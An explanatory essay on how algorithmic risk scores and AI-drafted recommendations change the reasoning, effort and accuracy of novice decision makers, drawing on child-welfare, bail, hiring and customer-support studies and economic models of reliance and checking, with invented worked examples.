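# How algorithmic predictions change the reasoning of novice decision makers

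## What does it mean for a prediction to change someone's reasoning?

Algorithmic decision support shows a person a machine's estimate or proposal and leaves the final decision to that person. Child-protection agencies, courts, employment offices and lenders have all tried it, often with staff who are new to the work. People usually judge these tools by whether they improve decisions. Their effect on the thinking behind those decisions is harder to observe, and it matters a good deal for someone who is still learning the job.

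Suppose a caseworker in her first month at a child-protection agency reads the account of a teacher who phoned about bruises on a seven-year-old. She skims the family's record, which lists four earlier reports, and then sees a risk score of 17 on a scale from 1 to 20. She decides to send an investigator and enters "visible injury, repeated reports" in the file as her reason.

The caseworker is invented, but her score works like a real one. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of such a tool in a Colorado county, covering 4,681 children. A statistical model there estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. It draws on several hundred facts, mostly about the household's past contact with the agency, and the current phone call is not among them. Workers know what goes into the score but get no explanation of why a particular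 child's score is high. (In the county a team of about five professionals decides together, while one of them writes notes.)

The score of 17 may have changed the caseworker's decision, because she might have closed the file without it. It may have changed her reasoning, for instance by sending her back to the four earlier reports she had only skimmed, even if she would have sent the investigator anyway. Seeing scores on a few hundred files may also have changed her skill, so that she spots a worrying history faster when there is no score, or no longer looks for such a history.

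Behaviour and beliefs need not change together. In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, Arni and Körtner (2026) followed 86 employment caseworkers in the Swiss canton of Fribourg who saw a predicted length of unemployment for a random half of their clients. The caseworkers scheduled more early follow-up meetings with clients whose predicted spell was short. Yet their own forecasts for those clients moved only slightly more than their forecasts for comparable clients without a prediction. Judging by behaviour alone would therefore have overstated how much the predictions changed the caseworkers' beliefs.

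### Predictions, recommendations and novices

A *prediction*, such as the number 17, is a machine's estimate of an unknown fact or future outcome. A *recommendation*, such as "send an investigator", is a machine's proposal of what to decide. Labels fall between the two. *Who decides?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reprints the points system that Kentucky used for defendants awaiting trial from 2011 to 2013, in which 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. These labels are still predictions, but they become recommendations once a rule attaches an action to them, such as release without bail for anyone at low risk.

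In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. If so, some judges changed their decisions for a reason unrelated to the defendant, and an observer who saw only the decisions could easily mistake this for a change in how they assessed risk.

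Predictions and recommendations can also be wrong in different ways. In the Colorado county, a score of 15 means a 14 percent chance of removal, and the top score of 20 means a 48 percent chance. If a child who scores 20 stays safely at home, the score was not necessarily mistaken, because about half of children with that score would be expected to. A recommendation such as "Investigate this family" can be wrong in a single case. So *over-reliance* (following a recommendation that is wrong) and *under-reliance* (rejecting one that is right) only make sense once someone has turned the score into a recommendation.

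Papers use terms for reliance inconsistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures, compares several classification schemes. When a person starts with a wrong answer, gets right advice and adopts it, the outcome is classed as "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another. A reader who compares over-reliance rates across papers without checking the definitions can therefore be comparing opposite outcomes.

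A *novice* is a person with little experience of the task at hand, and the studies also differ in whom they count as one. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, use the term for first-year undergraduates new to business and economics. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 121 people from an online platform and required no expertise in lending. These participants judged a dozen loan applications for a base payment of $1.50 plus a bonus and then left, so they had little reason to learn the task. A new caseworker is also inexperienced, but has had some training and has more reason to learn, because they answer to a supervisor and expect to do the work for years.

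### What counts as a complex case

*Task complexity* is how much a case demands of the person. Researchers have used the term for quite different things: the amount of evidence, conflicts within it, missing information, and how often people get the case wrong.

Jakubik and colleagues treated complexity as the amount of information in a case. They cut their loan data from 150 features to six to keep the task manageable for lay people. But a case with little information can also be hard. The Colorado agency trained its workers on cases where the score and the allegation conflict. A child with no history at the agency may be the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law obliges the agency to investigate. Another child may have a long history and a high score, while the caller describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. Neither case involves much reading, but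 it is hard to know which fact should decide the outcome.

Grimon and Mills used three measures of a complex case. The first was any sign of uncertainty in the team's notes, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", which appeared in 52 percent of cases. The second was a discussion of 15 minutes or more. The third was a recent hospital visit of a kind that may indicate maltreatment, which applied to 16 percent of the children. The highest correlation between any two of these was 0.16, so a case that is complex by one measure is at most slightly more likely to be complex by another. A claim that scores help "in complex cases" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

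A researcher who defines complex cases as those people often get wrong has partly decided the result before the experiment starts. If unaided people get a certain kind of case right 40 percent of the time, almost any decent machine has room to improve on them, but almost none does if they get it right 95 percent of the time.

A case can also be hard for a person but easy for an algorithm, or the reverse. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for groups of cases that are indistinguishable to a class of algorithms, meaning that none of them can predict much about who in the group will have the outcome. In a task of classifying chest X-rays, nearly 30 percent of patients fell into groups where human judgment could still improve on the algorithm. A physician who has examined the patient may know something that the image does not show. The caseworker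 similarly has the teacher's account, which the model lacks, though a novice may not be able to use that advantage.

### How a helpful machine can lower accuracy

*Decision quality* is how often the final decision is right against a stated standard. With a machine in the room it depends on both kinds of difficulty, and a simple piece of accounting shows how:

A = q·r + (1 − q)·s

Here A is the person's accuracy with the machine's help, q is the share of cases in which the machine is right, r is the person's accuracy in those cases, and s is the person's accuracy in the rest. The formula only adds up the person's right answers from the two groups of cases, so it assumes nothing about how the person behaves.

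Suppose the caseworker's agency, unlike the Colorado county, converts each score into a recommendation on whether to investigate. The numbers below are invented.

| | Simple files | Complex files |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right (q) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Novice is right when the machine is right (r) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Novice is right when the machine is wrong (s) | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Novice's accuracy with the machine (A) | 0.94 | 0.60 |
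| Novice's accuracy alone | 0.85 | 0.65 |

For the simple files, the sum is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.94, a gain of nine points over working alone. For the complex files, it is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60, a loss of five. The same person with the same tool does better on simple files and worse on complex ones, which is a sign reversal. Establishing a sign reversal in real data takes a statistical test, not just two differences with opposite signs.

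Splitting her unaided accuracy in the same way shows where the five points went. Suppose that, alone, she gets 70 percent of the complex files right when the machine is also right, and 57.5 percent when it is wrong, for an overall accuracy of 65 percent. With the machine's prediction, her accuracy on the first group rises to 90 percent, which adds 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 to her overall accuracy. Her accuracy on the second group falls to 15 percent, which subtracts 0.40 × 0.425 = 0.17. The predictions make her less accurate overall when the loss exceeds the gain. With these invented figures, that happens when the machine is right less than 68 percent of the time, so a machine can be right well over half the time and still make her decisions worse.

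How often she follows the machine is a poor guide to any of this. In the example, she follows it in about 95 percent of simple files and 88 percent of complex ones, so she defers less often in the files where deferring hurts her. Jakubik and colleagues illustrate the general point with a machine that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. In their test of 12 loans, 8 with right advice, that person would override the machine four times. Overriding the four wrong recommendations would give a score of 100 percent, while overriding four right ones would give 33.3 percent, even though the person follows the machine equally often in both cases.

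It matters which recommendations a person rejects. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who follows the machine whenever her own chance of being right falls below some cut-off. As the cut-off rises, she follows the machine more often, and her expected accuracy rises and then falls. It is highest when the cut-off equals the machine's accuracy, because she then defers only when the machine is more likely to be right than she is. To apply this rule, she has to know how likely she is to be right, and someone in her first month mostly doesn't know this.

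A low s does not prove that the machine misled anyone, either. Jakubik and colleagues count every wrong recommendation that a participant follows as over-reliance, but some of those participants would have made the same mistake alone. Novices make many mistakes alone, so that share could be large. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme, in which people answer, see the advice, then answer again. If the first answer is right and the advice wrong, switching counts as over-reliance and keeping the answer counts as correct self-reliance. If the first answer is wrong and the advice right, switching counts as correct reliance on the AI and keeping the answer counts as incorrect self-reliance. The scheme excludes cases where the first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine.

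*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets an even more demanding standard. It compares people's performance with the best that could be achieved by combining their own predictions with the machine's recommendations. This standard also assumes that people form a prediction before they see the machine's. Requiring them to state one first would ensure that they have one, but it might also make them think harder than they normally would.

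### Looking for the reasoning itself

The formula only covers whether answers are right or wrong, so two caseworkers could have the same A even if one reads every page and the other copies the recommendation. *Reasoning quality* is how well a person seeks evidence, weighs it and connects it to the conclusion, and it must be measured separately. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from the traces it leaves, and every kind of trace is flawed.

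A change in reasoning shows most obviously in the written justification, which a grader can score. Asirvatham and colleagues, several of whom work or have worked for OpenAI, gave 1,053 students 45 minutes to write about 180 words of advice on selling university merchandise to alumni. GPT-5, a language model, then scored each text from 1 to 5 on coherent logic, falsifiability (whether the student names conditions under which the advice would fail) and mechanisms (whether the student explains why a cause would have its effect). Human raters separately scored how good the advice was, which is the right design because a student can argue well for a bad plan.

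GPT-5 scored each text 30 times and the researchers averaged the results, which evens out random variation but does not remove any consistent bias in GPT-5's scoring. Human grading would not have been a reliable alternative. The human raters' agreement on the quality of the advice was 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and only 0.28 for the students who had neither special training nor a language model.

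A text records only what someone claims. Asirvatham and colleagues concede that their rubric covers the explicit content of the writing, not the thinking behind it. The caseworker typed "visible injury, repeated reports" after she had decided. Those may have been her reasons, or the 17 may have settled it and she then looked through the file for a justification. She would have written the same words either way. Even in the second case she might not be lying, since people may not know what influenced them. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) examined whether risk scores make people attend more to risk at the expense of other values. According to the trade publication Government Technology, participants who used the tools did give risk a higher priority, and they did not seem to realise that their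 thinking had shifted. Asking them for their reasons would therefore have missed the effect.

Recorded discussions get closer to the moment of decision. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers passed over scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. Final decisions alone could hardly have shown this. Grimon and Mills sorted the notes that teams typed during their discussions into 131 topics, then tested whether they could tell from the topics alone which teams had seen a score. Their method did only slightly better than guessing. Given one set of notes from a team that had seen a score and one from a team that had not, it would correctly identify which was which about 55% of the time, compared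 with 50% by chance. Notes leave out a great deal, and even a full transcript includes only what people are willing to say in front of colleagues, which may be very little for a new worker who is unsure of herself.

Researchers can also log which pages people open and for how long, or track their eye movements, without relying on what people say about their own reasoning. The log would record, for example, that the caseworker opened the old reports only after seeing the 17. But researchers cannot tell from the log whether she weighed what she read, and a short glance may mean either that she neglected a page or that she understood it quickly.

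A statistical estimate of weights goes at the question from the other end, by inferring from many judgments how much each piece of evidence counted. In its simplest form it concerns one number. Arni and Körtner write the caseworker's belief after seeing the prediction as

b̃ = λ·b + (1 − λ)·p

where b is her belief beforehand, p is the machine's prediction, and λ is the weight she keeps on her own view. If she expected 200 days of unemployment, the machine predicted 100, and she now expects 170, then λ is 0.7. A λ of 1 means that she ignored the machine. When b and p are equal, λ has no value at all, which is the problem of matching answers over again. Timing causes trouble as well. In Fribourg the second forecast came about three months after the first, by which time the caseworkers had learned a lot from the clients themselves, and only 37 percent of cases had both forecasts. Arni and Körtner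 sensibly tested only whether beliefs moved more with the prediction than without it, and made no attempt to estimate λ.

With more pieces of evidence, the method becomes a regression. A researcher takes several hundred decisions, estimates how strongly each fact in the files predicts them, and compares people who saw scores with people who did not. If earlier reports count for more among those who saw scores, the scores have shifted the weights. This method detects influences that people cannot report. However, it is less reliable when facts tend to occur together, as poverty and past reports might. Each weight is also an average over many cases and may not match the reasoning behind any single decision.

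The remaining method is to test novices on new cases without the machine. *Unaided performance* is the only one of these measures that bears directly on later skill, and novices can't fake it by writing well. A fair test needs a comparison group that practised for as long without the machine, because people improve with practice anyway. A bad result could mean that the novice failed to learn, or that she knows how to do the work but has lost the patience for it. Theories disagree about whether a prediction makes people put in more effort or less.

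### A number and a paragraph

These methods were easier to interpret when the machine produced only a number. A score of 17 contains no argument, so if the caseworker wants to justify her decision, she has to find the grounds herself, in the file or in the teacher's account. The score can direct her attention or lead her to stop reading, but the reasons she writes down are still her own work.

A language model can give reasons with its recommendation. Given the same file, it might recommend visiting the family because four reports in a short period suggest a pattern and the bruising fits the earlier allegations. The output already selects the evidence and connects it to the recommendation, so the caseworker can adopt the reasoning without doing any of it herself. She can also check that reasoning against the file and find, for example, that the model miscounted the reports. This is a real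 advantage over a bare score, which gives her no reasoning to check. Scores and language model answers are therefore different treatments, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other.

This difference most weakens the graded justification as evidence of reasoning. In the merchandising trial, some students had ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-4o, open in another browser tab. Access to it alone raised the score for coherent logic by about 0.45 standard deviations. The score measures the text, and an unknown part of the text came from ChatGPT, so the students may have reasoned better, no differently, or hardly at all.

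The accounting formula is also harder to apply to the merchandising trial. With a risk score and a fixed cut-off, anyone can calculate q in advance from old cases. In the trial, each student decided what to ask the model, so two students in the same group could get advice of different quality. The case also had no single right answer, only the raters' view of good marketing advice. To estimate q, researchers would have to collect the conversations and grade the model's advice separately from what the students did with it.

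## Why might a prediction make a person think more, or less?

Reading a risk score takes a second, while working through a family's record may take an hour. Thinking takes time and effort, so economists ask whether a prediction makes more of it worthwhile. Three economic models lead to different answers, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what the person still has to do once a prediction is available. Two explanations from psychology do not involve weighing effort against benefits.

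### Working out what each outcome is worth

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) divides a decision into prediction, which establishes what situation the person is in, and judgment, which here means working out what each action would be worth in that situation. A bank deciding whether to block a suspicious card payment needs a prediction of how likely fraud is. It also needs a judgment of how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer or to let a thief through. In the paper's model, the machine makes the prediction and, by assumption, only people can make the judgment.

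Some invented numbers show how the jobs interact. Suppose the caseworker's safe choice is to send an investigator, which is worth 10 whatever the family's situation. She could instead refer the family to voluntary support, which is worth either 16 or 0. The family's trouble has a 60 percent chance of being temporary and a 40 percent chance of being lasting. In either situation, support is equally likely to be worth 16 or 0, and she has to think to find out which.

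Without thinking, she values support at 8 on average, so she sends the investigator, which is worth 10. A prediction that the trouble is passing doesn't change her choice by itself, because support is still worth 8 on average. If she thinks about the likelier situation and finds that support is better there, choosing support is worth 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 8 = 12.8. Otherwise she sends the investigator, so thinking is worth 11.4 on average. With a prediction, she can limit her thinking to the situation she is in, and thinking is then worth 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10 = 13 on average.

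Thinking also causes delay. In the model, each period of thought has some chance of producing an answer, and each period of waiting shrinks the payoff. With a loss of 10 percent per day, the best policy depends on how quickly she tends to reach an answer:

| Chance of an answer per day | Without a prediction | With a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Takes the safe choice | Takes the safe choice |
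| 30% | Takes the safe choice | Thinks about the predicted situation |
| 50% | Thinks about the likelier situation | Thinks about the predicted situation |
| 90% | Thinks about the likelier situation, and then about the other if support looks better | Thinks about the predicted situation only |

So the same prediction leads one person to start thinking and another to think less. Agrawal and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which prediction and judgment are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable, until judgment becomes so easy that the person would have considered both situations without the prediction. Beyond that point they are substitutes. A novice is presumably slow at judging, which puts her near the top of the table, where a little more skill can determine whether the prediction prompts any thought.

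In the model, a complex environment has many possible situations, and the machine can identify only some of them. When it cannot identify the situation, the person takes the safe choice. Suppose all situations are equally likely and the machine can identify eight. If there are ten possible situations, it identifies the right one 80 percent of the time. If there are twenty, it does so only 40 percent of the time, and the caseworker has half as many chances to use her judgment. Complexity thus lowers the returns to both prediction and judgment, while a better machine raises them by identifying more situations. Agrawal and colleagues get this result partly because they assume that thinking is not worthwhile when the machine cannot identify the situation, an assumption an experienced caseworker might well dispute.

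A score may also change what a person thinks about. In the model's terms, a caseworker who rereads old reports to find out whether a child is in danger is doing the machine's job. The model implies that a score should shift her from that to asking what an investigation would achieve. A researcher could look for this shift in her written reasons. This reasoning applies much better to a bare score than to a language model, which will readily recommend what to do as well.

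### A better machine and less effort

The machine in that basic model is never wrong when it makes a prediction, so nobody has a reason to check it. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starts from a fallible machine. A recruiter must hire or reject a candidate, who is either good or bad. The machine produces a signal x between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher for good candidates. Its precision is a number, a. At a = 1 the signal is noise, and as a grows the signal approaches certainty. The chance that the candidate is good, given the signal, is

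P = p·x^(a−1) / [p·x^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − x)^(a−1)]

where p is the share of good candidates in the pool. The recruiter can act on P alone. Or she can make an effort, at a cost C, and learn the truth for certain. If a right decision is worth 1, effort gives her 1 − C, while going by the machine gives her P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. She therefore makes the effort only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

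Suppose half the candidates are good and C is 0.2. A signal of 0.7 from a machine with a = 2 means a 70 percent chance that the candidate is good, so she reads the application. The same signal from a machine with a = 4 means a 93 percent chance, so she doesn't read it.

Dell'Acqua concludes that joint accuracy is U-shaped in the machine's precision. It is perfect with a useless machine, because the recruiter checks everyone, and perfect again with a flawless one. In between, she sometimes trusts a signal that is wrong. (The claim about the useless machine needs p itself to lie between C and 1 − C. If 95 percent of candidates were bad, a recruiter with C = 0.2 would reject them all unread.)

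It follows that a better machine lowers accuracy only on the left side of the U, and which side a person is on depends on C. This cost is also the only place in the model where skill or complexity could enter. Take two machines that, working alone, are right about 75 and 85 percent of the time, again with half the candidates good. The formula gives these results:

- With C = 0.1, the recruiter checks 80 percent of candidates with the weaker machine and 49 percent with the better one. Her accuracy falls from 99.0 to 98.4 percent.
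- With C = 0.3, she checks 40 percent and then 20 percent. Her accuracy rises from 91.0 to 92.9 percent.

Both recruiters put in less effort, but only the one who finds it easier to make an effort becomes less accurate. If novices find it harder, the better machine should reduce the accuracy of experienced staff first, and in Dell'Acqua's own trial the loss did come mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

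The weak point in Dell'Acqua's argument is the assumption that effort always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but argues that with imperfect effort the U would become a J and still have a low point. The assumption is a bigger problem for a second result, that people who underrate the machine decide better because they check more. A novice who checks more may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

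### When is checking worth it?

A simplified example, again with invented numbers, allows for a person who checks imperfectly. The machine's recommendation is right with probability q. Checking catches a share d of its errors and costs the person c, and a right answer is worth V to her. She checks when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

V(1 − q)d > c

Let V = 100, d = 0.5 and c = 6. At q = 0.85, the expected gain from checking is 100 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5, which is more than c, so she checks. She catches half of the machine's errors, which raises joint accuracy to 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925. If the agency then buys a better machine, with q = 0.90, the gain from checking drops to 5, which is less than c. She stops checking, and joint accuracy falls to 0.90.

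By her own standards, she has not become careless. She got 86.5 with the old machine (92.5 minus 6 for checking), and she gets 90 with the new one. The lower accuracy hurts the agency and the families, who bear none of the burden of checking. A manager who wanted her to check again could raise V, the value of a right answer to her, instead of buying a worse machine. If V were 200, she would check at q = 0.90 as well, and accuracy would be 0.95.

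Suppose d is 0.3 for a novice, because she recognises fewer of the machine's errors, and c is 10 for a complex case, because there is more to go through.

| | d | c | Checks if q is below | Accuracy at q = 0.85 | Accuracy at q = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, simple case | 0.5 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.925 | 0.90 |
| Novice, simple case | 0.3 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Experienced, complex case | 0.5 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
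| Novice, complex case | 0.3 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In simple cases, the experienced worker loses 2.5 points with the better machine, while the novice gains 5 because the novice was not checking to begin with. Dell'Acqua's model has the same pattern, but here it does not depend on assuming that effort is infallible.

The table holds the machine's accuracy, q, fixed across simple and complex cases, which favors the machine. Suppose q drops to 0.70 in complex cases. The experienced worker would gain 15 from checking, more than the cost of 10, so she checks and reaches 0.85. The novice would gain only 9, so she follows the machine and stays at 0.70. Complexity raises both the cost of checking and the need for it, but in this example only the experienced worker checks.

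The example leaves out two things that matter particularly for novices. The first is that a check can overturn a right recommendation. At q = 0.85, a novice with d = 0.3 catches errors in 4.5 percent of all cases. If she also wrongly overturned a little over 5 percent of the right recommendations, she would lose that entire gain, and it would be sensible for her not to check.

She also has to know q, the share of cases the machine gets right. A machine that is right 85 percent of the time will get all of the first ten files right about one time in five. A new caseworker who saw such a run could easily put q above 0.88 and stop checking, even if she was skilled enough for checking to be worthwhile.

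The formula leaves out learning. If checking today makes a person better at spotting errors next month, checking is worth more than the formula implies. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately leave learning out of their basic model too, by assuming that what a person works out in one decision is of no use in the next. Because both models cover only a single decision, they are of little use for understanding how well people perform unaided.

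### Thinking harder after a surprise

A prediction can also make someone who was already sure less certain. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models a person with limited attention who decides how much effort to put into examining each case, an approach economists call rational inattention. The machine gives her part of the information without any effort on her part. This information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, as when software reads a scan correctly but the diagnosis also depends on what the patient tells the doctor.

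In the usual version of rational inattention, when all right answers are worth the same, a person examines a case until the odds in favour of one answer reach a certain level. If the odds are already that high, she doesn't examine the case at all. The harder it is for her to give a case attention, the lower that level is. As an illustration, suppose a hurried doctor is satisfied with odds of about 7 to 1 (88 percent sure) and an unhurried one with about 148 to 1 (99.3 percent sure).

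If 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, the odds that a given patient is healthy are 19 to 1 without software. Those odds are good enough for the hurried doctor, so she sends everyone home without an examination and is right about 950 of them.

Now software correctly clears 875 patients and flags the other 125, including all 50 who are ill. The odds that a flagged patient is healthy are only 3 to 2, so the doctor starts examining them. She examines each one until she is 88 percent sure of her diagnosis. In the end she calls about 46 of them ill and 79 healthy, and is wrong about some 15. Overall she is right about roughly 985 patients, up from 950. But she also tells five or six healthy people that they are ill, which she never did before, and she thinks hard about 125 cases instead of none.

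By contrast, the software reduces the unhurried doctor's workload. She used to examine all 1,000 patients because odds of 19 to 1 were not enough for her, and now she examines 125. Her effort, measured by how much uncertainty she has to resolve on her own, falls by about half.

*Human and Machine* establishes these patterns more generally. In its model, the machine's input always raises overall accuracy, but it can increase false positives, and it can increase effort when the person is most constrained, such as by time pressure or multitasking. In a press release on the paper, *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023), ESMT Berlin noted that managers are most tempted to bring in a machine when staff are overloaded, which is when it may add to the staff's work. If the machine mostly confirms what the person expected, errors and effort both fall.

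Boyacı and colleagues discuss busy people rather than inexperienced ones, but if concentrating takes a novice more effort, she should behave like the hurried doctor and think more after a surprising signal. However, a signal can surprise her only if she expected something else, and a caseworker in her first month may not know how often such calls turn out to be serious. If she starts by thinking the odds are even, she would have studied the file without a prediction, and seeing one can only make her more certain.

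The model's reassuring result on accuracy also depends on the machine's reports never being wrong. *Beyond the Black Box*, by the same three economists, relaxes this assumption by letting the machine be of high or low quality. If μ is the person's belief before the prediction and θ is the chance that the machine is high quality, a positive prediction moves her belief to μ(1 − θ) + θ. With μ = 0.3 and θ = 0.5, her belief rises to only 0.65, whereas the same prediction from a machine she fully trusted would have made her certain.

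In both Dell'Acqua's model and *Human and Machine*, people think more when they are unsure. The two seem to disagree about effort because the machine makes Dell'Acqua's unsure recruiter more confident, but makes the hurried doctor in *Human and Machine*, who starts out sure, doubt her judgment. Both models therefore predict that a caseworker in the Colorado county who expected a routine call would think more after seeing the top score of 20, since the 48 percent chance of removal at that score is almost a coin toss. A 95 percent chance would leave her less unsure, so the models would not predict the same increase in thinking.

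### Anchoring and mental load

Psychologists would explain much of this without assuming that the caseworker calculates anything. In *anchoring*, a person starts from the first answer she sees and adjusts too little away from it. A caseworker who sees the 17 before forming a view starts from it, and may then notice the facts that fit it more readily than the ones that don't. Novices should be more susceptible because they have no firm view of their own to weigh against the number. Anyone with a complex file should also be more susceptible, because ambiguous evidence is compatible with many answers, including ones close to the anchor.

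Anchoring and rational reliance both leave the final answer close to the machine's. A researcher could separate the two by showing people a random number and telling them it is random. In Dell'Acqua's model this is a machine with a = 1, which a rational person ignores. If people's answers still move towards the number, they are anchoring. This test is easy to run in a laboratory with invented files, but no agency could run it on real children.

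Changing the reward for a right answer is another way to test whether someone is weighing up whether to check or is simply anchored. In the checking example, doubling the reward led the person to check again. A larger reward should affect anchoring much less, because a person who is unaware of the prediction's influence cannot decide to resist it. Changing the machine's stated accuracy is a similar test. Raising it from 85 to 90 percent should matter to someone who is weighing up whether to check, but should hardly affect someone who is simply anchored.

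Many experiments ask people for their own answer before they see the machine's. If people then move less towards the machine's answer, they may be anchored to their own, but they may also be responding rationally, because they have already made the effort that the machine might have saved them.

The other psychological explanation is *mental load*, the amount a person has to keep in mind at once. People can hold only a few facts in mind, and a family's record may contain hundreds. A score condenses many of those facts into one number, which could leave the caseworker more able to think properly about the teacher's account. This should help most with novices, who have not yet learned which parts of a file they can skip, and with cases that are complex because there is a lot to read. It should help little with a short file in which two facts suggest opposite conclusions.

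This explanation resembles the prediction of Agrawal and colleagues, because in both cases the machine does one part of the work and the person thinks better about the rest. Giving caseworkers a tidy summary of the record, with no estimate of what will happen, would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the benefit comes from relieving mental load, the summary should produce much of it. Under Agrawal and colleagues' model of judgment, the summary should help only to the extent that the caseworker can use it to identify which situation she is in.

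Suppose that researchers ask half of the participants to remember a seven-digit number while they judge each case. If predictions work by relieving mental load, they should save these participants the most effort. The model of limited attention in *Human and Machine* implies that a surprising prediction should make these participants in particular work harder. The researchers would need to analyse surprising and unsurprising predictions separately, because large effects in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

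A log of the pages a caseworker opens would help show whether the score relieved her mental load or she decided that checking wasn't worth it. If the score relieved her load, she should spend less time on the old reports and at least as much on the teacher's account. If she decided not to check, she should spend less time on both.

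## Do novices gain more than experienced workers, and are they misled more?

A caseworker in her first month gets more cases wrong on her own than a colleague with ten years' experience, so good advice can correct more of her mistakes. She is also less able to spot bad advice. In the accounting formula, good advice raises r, her accuracy when the machine is right, and bad advice lowers s, her accuracy when it is wrong. Researchers have mostly studied one or the other. Workplace studies measure how much more people get done with a tool, which combines the effects of right and wrong advice. In medical experiments, researchers plant wrong advice and count how often readers follow it.

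### Drafted replies in customer support

The best-known evidence that novices gain most comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), a study of 5,172 customer support agents working for a large company that sells business software. The company gave agents, at different times, an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant follows the chat and suggests what to write next, and the agent can send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

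With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and the less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30 percent more. Agents with two months of experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who worked without it. The most skilled and experienced agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

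Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the model learns what the most productive agents write and passes it on to everyone else. Consistent with this, the low-skilled agents' messages became more like those of the high-skilled agents. This would also explain why the best agents gained so little, since the suggestions resembled what they already did. The best agents nevertheless followed the suggestions more over time, even though doing so slightly lowered the quality of their work, so novices are evidently not the only people who follow harmful advice.

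The company phased the assistant in but did not randomise the order, so agents who got it early may have differed from those who got it late. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents a similar assistant, which drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution at the start of each chat.

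The average effects were small. Agents with the assistant identified the problem about three seconds faster, and their customers' ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Customers were no less likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The effects were small partly because agents used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats.

All of these agents had less than a year in the job, and most had four or five months, so by tenure they were all novices. But when Ni and colleagues divided them into five groups by their earlier customer ratings, the lower-rated agents improved most. The top fifth got worse ratings than before, and more of their customers came back with the same problem.

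Over-reliance probably doesn't explain the top agents' decline, because they used the assistant less than others and were more sceptical of it. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted these agents' routine. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and when the top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Being new to a job is different from being bad at it, since in this trial the agents' earlier performance made a large difference even though their tenure barely varied.

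### A lower starting point

Novices gain more partly because they make more mistakes for the machine to correct. Suppose a machine is right in 85 percent of cases and everyone copies it. A novice who gets 60 percent right alone gains 25 percentage points. A colleague who gets 80 percent right gains 5, and one who gets 90 percent right loses 5. The novice gains the most, even though all three use the machine in the same way.

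Whether novices gain more also depends on the unit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that help raises a novice's accuracy from 60 to 72 percent and an experienced worker's from 90 to 95 percent. The novice gains more percentage points, 12 against 5, but eliminates only 30 percent of her mistakes, while the experienced worker eliminates half. Similarly, a 30 percent rise for someone who resolves two problems an hour adds 0.6 problems an hour, the same as a 15 percent rise for someone who resolves four. The choice of unit can't explain the whole pattern in customer support, because the best agents there gained almost nothing in any unit.

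Sorting people by past performance creates another problem. If an agent had terrible ratings last month because of a run of angry customers, her ratings will recover whether or not she gets an assistant. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that recovery would look like an effect of the assistant. The Alibaba trial avoids this problem because the agents without the assistant included people who had been just as unlucky.

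A large gain among novices is weak evidence that they reason better with the algorithm, since copying its predictions produces the same gain. The distinction need not matter to a manager who only wants fewer mistakes.

### IT workers who turned down good advice

In the experiment described by Allen and Choudhury in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, the newest workers did much worse with the tool than without it, so low initial performance does not guarantee a large gain.

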